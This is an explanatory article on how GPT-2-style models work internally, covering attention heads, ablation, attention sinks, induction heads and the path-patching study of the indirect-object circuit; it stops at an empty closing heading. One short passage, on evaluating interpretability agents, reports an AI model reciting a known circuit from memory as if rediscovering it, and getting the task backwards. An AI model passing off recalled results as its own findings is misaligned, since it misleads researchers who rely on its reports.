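# How attention heads, causal tracing and attention sinks explain GPT-2-style language models

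## GPT-2's parts and the two tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what each internal part of a trained neural network does. Much of what it has revealed about language models comes from studying GPT-2, a family of four models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next fragment across roughly eight million web documents. Its abilities come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, rather than from hand-written rules about grammar or geography.

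Researchers have studied two small abilities of GPT-2-style models especially closely: completing a fact about a named subject, and naming the person who receives something in a sentence. They have also closely studied the attention sink, an oddity of the attention mechanism that appears in most models of the same general design. To follow this work, a reader needs to know what happens to a prompt inside the model.

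### One prompt through the model

GPT-2 is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the paper that presented GPT-2, gives the vocabulary's size as 50,257. A space belongs to the token that follows it, so "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma.

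Each token number selects a learned vector, the token embedding, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. Attention by itself is almost unaffected by word order, so the model adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. There is one such vector for each position from 1 to 1,024, the maximum number of tokens GPT-2 can handle. These vectors are called absolute position embeddings (many later models encode the distance between tokens instead). "Mary" therefore enters the model as the vector for "Mary" plus the vector for position 2.

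That sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

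$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. Because every step is an addition, the final vector is exactly the embedding plus everything that every component wrote there. This is what makes it possible to ask how much one head contributed.

The MLP, or feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at the same position. Layer normalisation rescales a copy of the stream as input to each attention layer and MLP. At each position, it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This leaves the stream itself unchanged, so individual coordinates can grow very large.

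After the last layer, one more normalisation and a final matrix turn the vector into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these into probabilities. Its prediction of the next word uses only the vector at the last position, here position 14. "Mary" is at position 2, and MLPs don't mix positions, so attention heads must have carried whatever the model uses about Mary from position 2 to position 14, perhaps in several steps.

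### How an attention head computes its output

A head computes three shorter vectors from the normalised stream at each position. The query encodes what the position looks for, the key encodes what it offers for matching, and the value is what it passes on if another position attends to it. In GPT-2 small each has 64 numbers. For position $i$ reading from position $j$, the attention weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})} \quad (j \le i), \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad (j > i)$$

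with $d = 64$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range, since dot products of longer vectors tend to be bigger and, as Vaswani and colleagues suspected, very large scores leave training with almost no gradient to follow. The zero for later positions is the causal mask. In practice the program sets those scores to minus infinity before exponentiating, so that no token can draw on text that comes after it. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total is the operation called softmax.

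The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues stressed that an attention head's computation separates cleanly into two parts. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there.

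The example below shows a consequence of the softmax. The text so far is "When Mary and", and a head is computing its output at the third token. Each value is a single number instead of 64: 0 for "When", 5 for "Mary" and −2 for "and". The scores are invented and already divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The last column gives the weighted average before the output matrix is applied.

| Case | Scores for "When", "Mary", "and" | Weights | Average |
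|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" matches the query | 0, 4, 0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 4.8 |
| Nothing matches | −4, −4, −4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Nothing matches, but "When" keeps its score | 0, −4, −4 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 |

In the first row, $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, so "Mary" gets 54.6/56.6 of the attention. In the second row, all three scores are equally poor, but the weights still add up to one, so each token gets a third. Scores of −100 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A head can't attend to nothing, so here it writes a meaningless blend of the three tokens into the stream. In the third row, it comes much closer to writing nothing, because nearly all the weight falls on a token whose value is zero.

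An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), this attention may carry no information. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran the smallest GPT-2 on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, a mixture of ordinary prose, mathematics and code. In most of the model's layers, tokens in the second half of a text gave position 1 an average of 56 per cent of their attention.

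### Sizes and layer numbers

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and about 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The original paper reported 117 million parameters for the small model. OpenAI later corrected this to 124 million, but both figures are still in use.

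Researchers name a head by its layer and its position within that layer, counting both from 0. Head 9.6 is therefore the seventh head of the tenth layer, and the heads of GPT-2 small run from 0.0 to 11.11.

Not every paper numbers layers this way. Ran-Milo and colleagues call the first layer 1, so their layers 4 to 11 out of 12 exclude the first three and the last. The formulas of Meng and colleagues also start the layers at 1, using 0 for the embedding. For GPT-2 small, Hugging Face's code returns a list of 13 hidden states, the embedding followed by the output of each layer. Counting from 0, entry 9 is therefore what head 9.6 reads, not what its layer produces. An apparent one-layer disagreement between two papers may come only from how they number layers.

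### The two tasks

The prompt about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built the test sentences in *Interpretability in the Wild* by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The opening clause names two people. The main clause repeats the name of one of them, the subject, who gives something to the other. The correct continuation is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Four positions have standard labels: IO for the recipient's name (position 2 in the example), S1 and S2 for the first and second mentions of the subject (positions 4 and 10), and END for the last token (position 14). The recipient is named first in the opening clause of some sentences and second in others, so a model cannot succeed by always copying the first name.

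The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name (the recipient) minus the logit of the wrong one (the subject). Over more than 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those words and compares only the two names.

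The factual task looks simpler. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues, who studied the task mainly in GPT-2 XL, treated each fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being in the downtown of) and an object (Seattle), and measured the probability of the object. Unlike "Mary", which a model can copy from the prompt, "Seattle" appears nowhere in the prompt and has to come from the weights, which raises the question of which weights are responsible.

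### Why researchers still use GPT-2

These models are tiny and weak by 2026 standards, but researchers still use them. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), for example, studies GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. One reason is that anyone can download the weights, run thousands of altered forward passes with little compute, and retrain the model under changed conditions. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), from the neighbouring study of how models learn language, compares GPT-2 small to the white mice used in biology. Researchers also need to test new methods on cases where they already have some idea of the answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small alongside three newer models partly because the field has studied it extensively.

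The mouse comparison assumes that findings carry over to larger models, which is open to doubt. *MIB* itself warns that a less capable model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. A small model also isn't necessarily easier to interpret. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that researchers propose carries out a task. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six models and found that the design of the attention layers predicted how compact a circuit was better than the number of parameters did. Circuits were more spread out in models where every head has its own keys and values, as in GPT-2, than in models where groups of heads share them.

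The circuit's fame is also a problem, because an AI system that "rediscovers" it may only be reciting it, and inaccurately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which the AI model Claude names the paper by Wang and colleagues and lists its types of head from memory. The same response gets the task backwards, giving the repeated name as the right answer.

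Researchers have also used the tasks on newer models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran the indirect-object task on five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and all five scored 100 per cent.

### Observing and intervening

Observing a head's attention weights might show that it reads from "Mary" at the last token, but not whether the head affects the answer. The value it copies could be close to zero, or a later component could cancel it. To find out, a researcher has to intervene by changing the head's output, running the rest of the model, and checking what happens to the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong after it is damaged.

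Ablation means removing a component's contribution. The common methods differ in what they substitute for the missing output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and its difference from that average on the current prompt. Suppose a head writes 5 on average into some coordinate, 7 on the current prompt and 4 on another prompt drawn at random.

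- Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0, which removes the average and the departure together.
- Mean ablation replaces it with 5, so only what is particular to this prompt disappears.
- Resample ablation replaces it with 4, a value that the head really does produce, though on a different text.

Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. Later layers may have come to depend on the average of 5 as a constant, in which case setting the value to 0 disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and used means instead. However, a mean preserves whatever all the reference prompts have in common. A mean over ordinary indirect-object sentences would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which is half the solution, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

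Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A replacement value deletes information, but it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. They searched for the constant that did the least harm when put in a component's place. For the median head or MLP, this constant did only 11 per cent of the harm of zero ablation, 18 per cent of that of resampling and 33 per cent of that of using the mean. All of these replacements remove the same information about the prompt, so the excess harm must come from spoofing. By this measure, most of the harm from zero ablation in GPT-2 small has little to do with what the component was contributing.

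More reassuringly, Li and Subramani report a correlation of 0.97 between the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation in their five newer models. But they removed whole circuits and compared the drops across pairs of tasks, and two methods can rank removals in the same order while producing drops of different sizes. A figure for the importance of a single head in GPT-2 means little unless we know what the experimenters put in its place.

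## What attention patterns and head weights show

Researchers can learn a good deal about an attention head without changing the model. They can run text through the model and record where the head attends, or they can study the head's weight matrices without running any text. Both methods take little compute, but they can suggest explanations that turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

### Attention maps of GPT-2 small

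*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia. Many heads follow recognisable patterns. Head 10.10 attends from the letters of an acronym back to the phrase it abbreviates. Head 11.2 attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", where the next word is likely to be a state or a country. Head 9.0 gives 43 per cent of its attention to nouns, against an average of 21 per cent across all heads.

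Such maps can make a head seem sensitive to grammar when it isn't. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention connects two grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Head 4.11 scored highest, at 0.42, but it attends almost entirely to the previous token. Its pattern barely changes between texts, scoring 0.004 on a variability scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring tokens in these sentences have a 42 per cent chance of being grammatically related, so a head that always attends one token back gets 0.42 without responding to grammar.

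Head 5.1 attended farther back on average than any other head, 14.2 tokens, and usually concentrated on a single word in a phrase that had occurred before. The attention map showed that the head could find repeated phrases, but not how it did so. An explanation of how such heads work came two years later, from the weights of much smaller models.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

The split that Elhage and colleagues drew between reading and copying has a compact form. Let $x_i$ be the normalised residual stream at position $i$, and leave out bias terms and the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. Then

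$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the query-key matrix and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ the output-value matrix. In GPT-2 small both are 768 by 768, but each is a product that passes through a vector of only 64 numbers. A head can therefore carry only a small part of what the stream holds at a position.

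Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In the one-layer model, heads read from the token embeddings and write to the logits directly. Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by the embedding matrix on one side and the final matrix on the other therefore gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With some 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. A second table, built from $W_{QK}$, gives the attention score between every pair of tokens.

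The large entries in these tables reveal three-token patterns and some predictable mistakes. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely when it attends from "in" back to "keep", and makes "bay" more likely when it attends from "at" back to "keep". Its output depends only on "keep", so it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

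They also found that most heads in the one-layer model copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. Their test used the eigenvalues of the output-value table. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is, roughly, a group of tokens that raise their own logits, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. Ten of the 12 heads passed. The test isn't proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. Wang and colleagues later used a different copying score on the heads that supply the name in the indirect-object task.

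In a deeper model such as GPT-2, heads read a stream that earlier layers have already changed, so a table built from embeddings describes only part of their input. Researchers can still multiply the vector that a head writes on a given prompt by the final matrix. Because the stream is a sum, the result is the head's direct contribution to every logit, provided they hold fixed the scale that the last normalisation applied on that prompt.

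For example, if the stream had two numbers instead of 768, a head might write (2, 1) at the last position. If the final matrix had the rows (1.5, 0) for "Mary" and (0.5, 1) for "John", the head would add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and 2 to that of "John", raising the logit difference by 1.

This calculation measures only a head's direct contribution to the logits. A head can also matter because a later head uses its output, in which case the first head's direct contribution may be close to zero. Previous-token heads like 4.11 often work this way.

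### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the text contains some token A followed by B, and A comes up again, the head raises the logit of B. Suppose the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", with "D" at position 5 and "urs" at position 6, and that "D" comes up again at position 20. According to Elhage and colleagues, two heads in different layers produce the continuation:

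1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5. It writes into the stream at position 6 a record that the preceding token was "D".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for position 6 from that stream, so the key carries the record.
3. At position 20 the induction head's query encodes the current token, "D". It matches the key at position 6, and the head attends there.
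4. The output-value matrix copies what it finds at position 6, which raises the logit of "urs".

The second step is key composition, in which one head's output becomes part of another head's key. This is why the later head attends to the token *after* the earlier "D" rather than to the "D" itself. It is also why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, which have no earlier head to provide that output. A later head can also use an earlier head's output in its query, which changes where it attends, or in its value, which changes what it passes on.

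The weights of the two-layer model fit this account. The query-key term that runs through the previous-token head had positive eigenvalues, as expected of a matrix that matches identical tokens, and so did the output-value matrices, as expected of copying. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language could not help. However, a software bug caused errors in the original diagram of which heads feed into which. In the corrected version, the previous-token head is still central, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the four steps describe the simplest version of the mechanism.

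Because weights are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's logit (copying). A head can meet this definition whatever mechanism produces the behaviour.

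Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most of this improvement. The heads appeared during the same short period of training in which the improvement jumped. They rate the evidence as strong for small models without MLPs, where it includes experiments that removed the heads, but the evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement in large models is correlational.

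GPT-2 small has several induction heads. Two of them, heads 5.1 and 5.5, are in the same layer but need different amounts of matching text. Head 5.5 responds to a single matching token, so in A B … A it attends to B. Head 5.1 mostly needs at least two matching tokens in a row, so in A B C … A B it attends to C. When long repeats in real text were edited so that only the last token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while head 5.5's was still about 0.45. GPT-2 medium shows signs of the same division. Vig and Belinkov had already singled out head 5.1 for its attention to repeated phrases.

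Most text contains nothing for an induction head to repeat, and the head then attends to the first token. The blog post *Attention sink* shows this for GPT-2. It selects heads by their behaviour on 25 random tokens repeated once, then tests the same heads on 128 tokens of ordinary text, where they attend overwhelmingly to the first token. Researchers call a head in this state dormant. Anyone who saw only its attention map on ordinary text might wrongly conclude that the first token was the most important one.

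### Correcting the maps for the sink

This problem affects much of GPT-2 small. Vig and Belinkov found that 57 per cent of all attention went to the first token, and more than 97 per cent in some heads. They called this null attention and excluded it from their other measurements. The visualisation tool presented in *AttentionViz* (2023) similarly lets the user hide the first token to see the remaining pattern.

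Hiding the token assumes that it contributes nothing, so it is better to measure its contribution. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length (the norm) of the vector the head would write if it attended only to that token. Elhage and colleagues drew their attention maps similarly, because a head may use some token as a resting position, where the value vector will be small.

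The numbers below are invented, for a head at the third token of "When Mary and". For the last column, we assume that all the vectors lie along one line and that the vector for "When" points the opposite way from the other two.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of vector | Weight × length | Signed share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When" | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.82 |
| "Mary" | 0.08 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
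| "and" | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

In the raw map, the head appears to attend mostly to "When". After each attention weight is multiplied by the length of its token's vector, "Mary" ranks first, with more than half of the total. The head's output is also small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that the output can't be longer than the sum of these products, which is 1.45 here, whereas full attention to "Mary" would have produced a vector of length 10.

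Measurements in GPT-2 small fit this account. In the middle layers, the key and value vectors at the first position are much shorter than those at later positions. The first position still receives most of the attention because a dot product depends on direction as well as length, and the longer keys at later positions mostly point away from the queries. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also reports short keys and values at the sink in the much larger DeepSeek-14B, although the residual stream at the sink is orders of magnitude larger than at ordinary tokens.

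*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) warned that tokens with little attention can have much longer value vectors. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. But *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value lengths within a head are close to constant once the first token is excluded. If that holds generally, correcting for length mainly removes the distortion from the sink and leaves the ranking of the other tokens much as it was.

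Length alone still misses direction, because vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token's vector pushes along the head's actual output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the output matrix. These shares add up to one, but individual shares can be negative. In the table's last column, the output is 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.45 = 0.55, and "When" has a share of −0.82 because it cancels part of what the other tokens contribute.

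Cunningham and Cirone compared the measures in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest, except for attention sinks, and checked how much worse the predictions became. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Measures that included vector length did better, and those that included direction did best.

They also found that the sink's vector tends to point away from the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, its average cosine with other tokens' vectors was about −0.2, while those vectors averaged about +0.2 with one another. Shrinking the sink's value towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse, so the value matters even though it is small. Their explanation is that it cancels the sum of many weak, unwanted contributions. In the one-line example above, cancellation is exact when the sink gets about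 95 per cent of the attention; at 100 per cent the head writes −0.5 instead of zero. They did not test GPT-2, so the same may not hold there, but the result is evidence against treating first-token attention as a perfect "off" position.

### First-token attention across the BLOOM models

Averages such as 57 per cent don't show how much heads differ. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, measured first-token attention for every head in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Most heads gave the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80 per cent of it. Depending on the model, between 31 and 44 per cent of heads gave it more than half of their attention. Schallon classed 242 of the 384 heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model as healthy.

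The gap between the humps contains more heads than the paper suggests. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 18 heads with index 5 in layers 5 to 22 had first-token shares from 0.17 to 0.67, and several were close to the dividing line. The classification also relies on a single diagnostic prompt. Schallon reports stable results across prompts, but an induction head can look collapsed on one text and active on another.

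A more serious problem is that the paper's explanation for which heads collapse contradicts its own formula. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, with a different slope for each head. The collapse is concentrated in the high-numbered heads, and Schallon attributes it to especially steep slopes, but the formula gives those heads the gentlest slopes. In a layer of 16 heads, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens is about 71 for head 0 and 0.4 for head 15. More likely, a steep slope keeps most of the text from attending to the first token, while a gentle one leaves that token available as a sink. GPT-2 has no such slopes, so the BLOOM proportions don't carry over to it.

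Schallon reset 108 of the collapsed heads and retrained only those heads on web text, after which all 108 attended more widely. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 32.4 to 29.3 on fresh web text but rose from 21.5 to 29.6 on a set of varied prompts. Extra training on web text could produce both changes by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the old attention pattern was wasting capacity.

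### Whether a head has one job

Naming a head after a striking attention pattern can also suggest that the head has only one job. In GPT-2 small, head 10.2 helps copy a number that appeared earlier and complete web addresses. Zero-ablating it damages both kinds of prediction noticeably more than zero-ablating the other heads in its layer. A researcher who had tested only numbers would have called it a number-copying head.

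Most attention heads seem to do several jobs. One way to list a head's jobs is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. A human annotator looked at the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small, and judged all ten to be related for only 14 of the 144 heads. Even those 14 may have other jobs, since ten features are a small sample.

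One job can also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. Each of its 100,000 features could move information along its own weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They then trained a version in which every feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the original layer equally well, and its features more often linked tokens with no apparent connection.

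Jobs also seem to be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one dictionary on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. Some saving is unsurprising, because both layers read from the same residual stream and will share some of its content. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments discussed at a lab meeting. They measured how compactly a set of features describes the model, which is weaker evidence than showing that later layers use those features. Still, if the results hold up, a single head is often the wrong unit to assign a job to.

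None of these dictionaries explains why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues note that when a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options, all the interesting logic is in choosing which option to attend to. They tried to break queries and keys into matching pairs of features. In almost every variant, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the success in reproducing the attention patterns, and adding more features barely helped.

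## Swapping activations between prompts to find the indirect-object circuit

Finding out why a head attends where it does is easier on a single narrow task, because researchers can change what one earlier component passes to that head and check whether its attention moves. Wang and colleagues did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that directly change the two names' scores, then the heads those depend on, until they reached the earliest layers. The resulting circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, and 1.1 per cent of all pairings of a head with a token position.

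Wang and colleagues had to explain why the model strongly prefers the recipient's name, by an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure would produce this preference: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They argue that the heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### Prompts with three names

Wang and colleagues mainly used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with the activation from a run on another prompt. The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment tests. For each indirect-object sentence, they made a partner from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in the partner, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. If a head carries only the information that a recipient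 should come next, its output will be much the same in both sentences, and swapping it will change little. A large change means that the head carries information about which names occur and which one repeats.

They also used the three-name prompts for mean ablation, averaging each head's output separately for each template. An average across templates would mix outputs from unrelated parts of a sentence. For example, position 10 is the second "John" in the example sentence but a full stop in "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to".

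### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head affects the output, but not which route the effect takes. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference by writing directly to the final residual stream, and another 1 through a later head that reads its output. Replacing the head's output everywhere would lower the logit difference by 3, without showing how much came through each route. Path patching replaces the output only along chosen routes from a sender head to a set of receivers, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value inputs of later heads.

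To measure how head 7.9 affects the queries of head 9.9, for example, the method runs the model four times:

1. Run the three-name prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving 7.9 its output from the three-name prompt and holding all other heads at their stored outputs from the original. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the query that 9.9 would now have.
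4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the query of 9.9 to the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route that passes through another head, such as one from 7.9 through 8.6 to 9.9. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect in these experiments may still depend on MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

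### Heads that write the name

They first took each head at END as the sender and the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered it sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend from END to the recipient's name, with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. In one test, they compared a head's attention to each name with how much its output added to that name's logit, and found a correlation above 0.81 across 500 prompts.

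For the other test, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix, as if the head had attended only to that name. They then converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three heads passed more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. This copy score tests the names directly, whereas the eigenvalue test of Elhage and colleagues summarises a whole table of tokens. Wang and colleagues called the three heads Name Movers.

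Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have similar attention patterns but lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of the output-value matrix reversed, their copy score was 98 per cent, against 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. (The circuit also includes eight Backup Name Movers, which take over when the main three are missing.)

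### Heads that steer the Name Movers

A Name Mover copies the name it attends to, so the model's choice between "Mary" and "John" depends mainly on where these heads attend. Because of the causal mask, the key at "Mary" can't contain the information that "John" occurs again later, so that information is probably in the query at END.

Wang and colleagues used path patching, with the Name Movers' queries as receivers, to identify heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to S1 and less to the recipient. The team named these four the S-Inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject.

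The S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51 from END. They attend little to S1, an earlier position, yet they change how much attention it receives. Some other head must therefore have already written information about S1 into the residual stream at S2.

### Heads that detect the repetition

The next receivers were the values of the S-Inhibition heads at S2. Four heads mattered most. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called Duplicate Token heads, attend from S2 back to S1, the earlier occurrence of the same name. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, as induction heads do.

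Path patching into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 showed that they rely on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. All these heads behaved as their names suggest on a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores.

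Three more heads have weaker effects through the keys of the S-Inhibition heads: 0.10, which resembles a Duplicate Token head, and 5.8 and 5.9, which resemble induction heads. Wang and colleagues included all three but called them "fuzzy". Head 5.8, for instance, gives the token after S1 less than a tenth of its attention. The two main Duplicate Token heads lower the logit difference through these keys but raise it through the values.

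### The token signal and the position signal

The S-Inhibition heads could steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" by passing on either of two signals. The first, which Wang and colleagues called the token signal, is the name itself, and would make the Name Movers avoid any "John". The second, the position signal, is where the name first occurred, and would make them avoid that position whatever name is there.

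In ordinary prompts the two signals always agree. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts, took the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads, and inserted them into the run on the original prompt. The table shows their six conditions applied to the Mary and John sentence. "Alice" and "Tom" stand for random names, and the logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in the original sentence.

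| Prompt supplying the S-Inhibition outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| When Alice and Tom …, Tom gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
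| When Tom and Alice …, Tom gave | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the fourth row, the S-Inhibition heads still pass on the correct name, "John", but the position signal now refers to the position of "Mary". The logit difference falls to −0.99, so the model prefers the wrong name. The position signal therefore outweighs the token signal. With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

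The last column comes from a formula in which the two effects simply add:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each variable is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the names are unrelated. The average error is about 7 per cent of the baseline. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9 regardless of the token signal, so the two signals work nearly independently.

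To find where the position signal comes from, Wang and colleagues then patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with outputs from prompts in which that signal was altered. This caused at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that they saw when patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When the donor prompts had different names in the same places, the figure was less than 8 per cent. These heads therefore supply most of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The token signal probably comes from S2 itself, where the stream starts out as the embedding of "John".

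### The Mary and John prompt from start to finish

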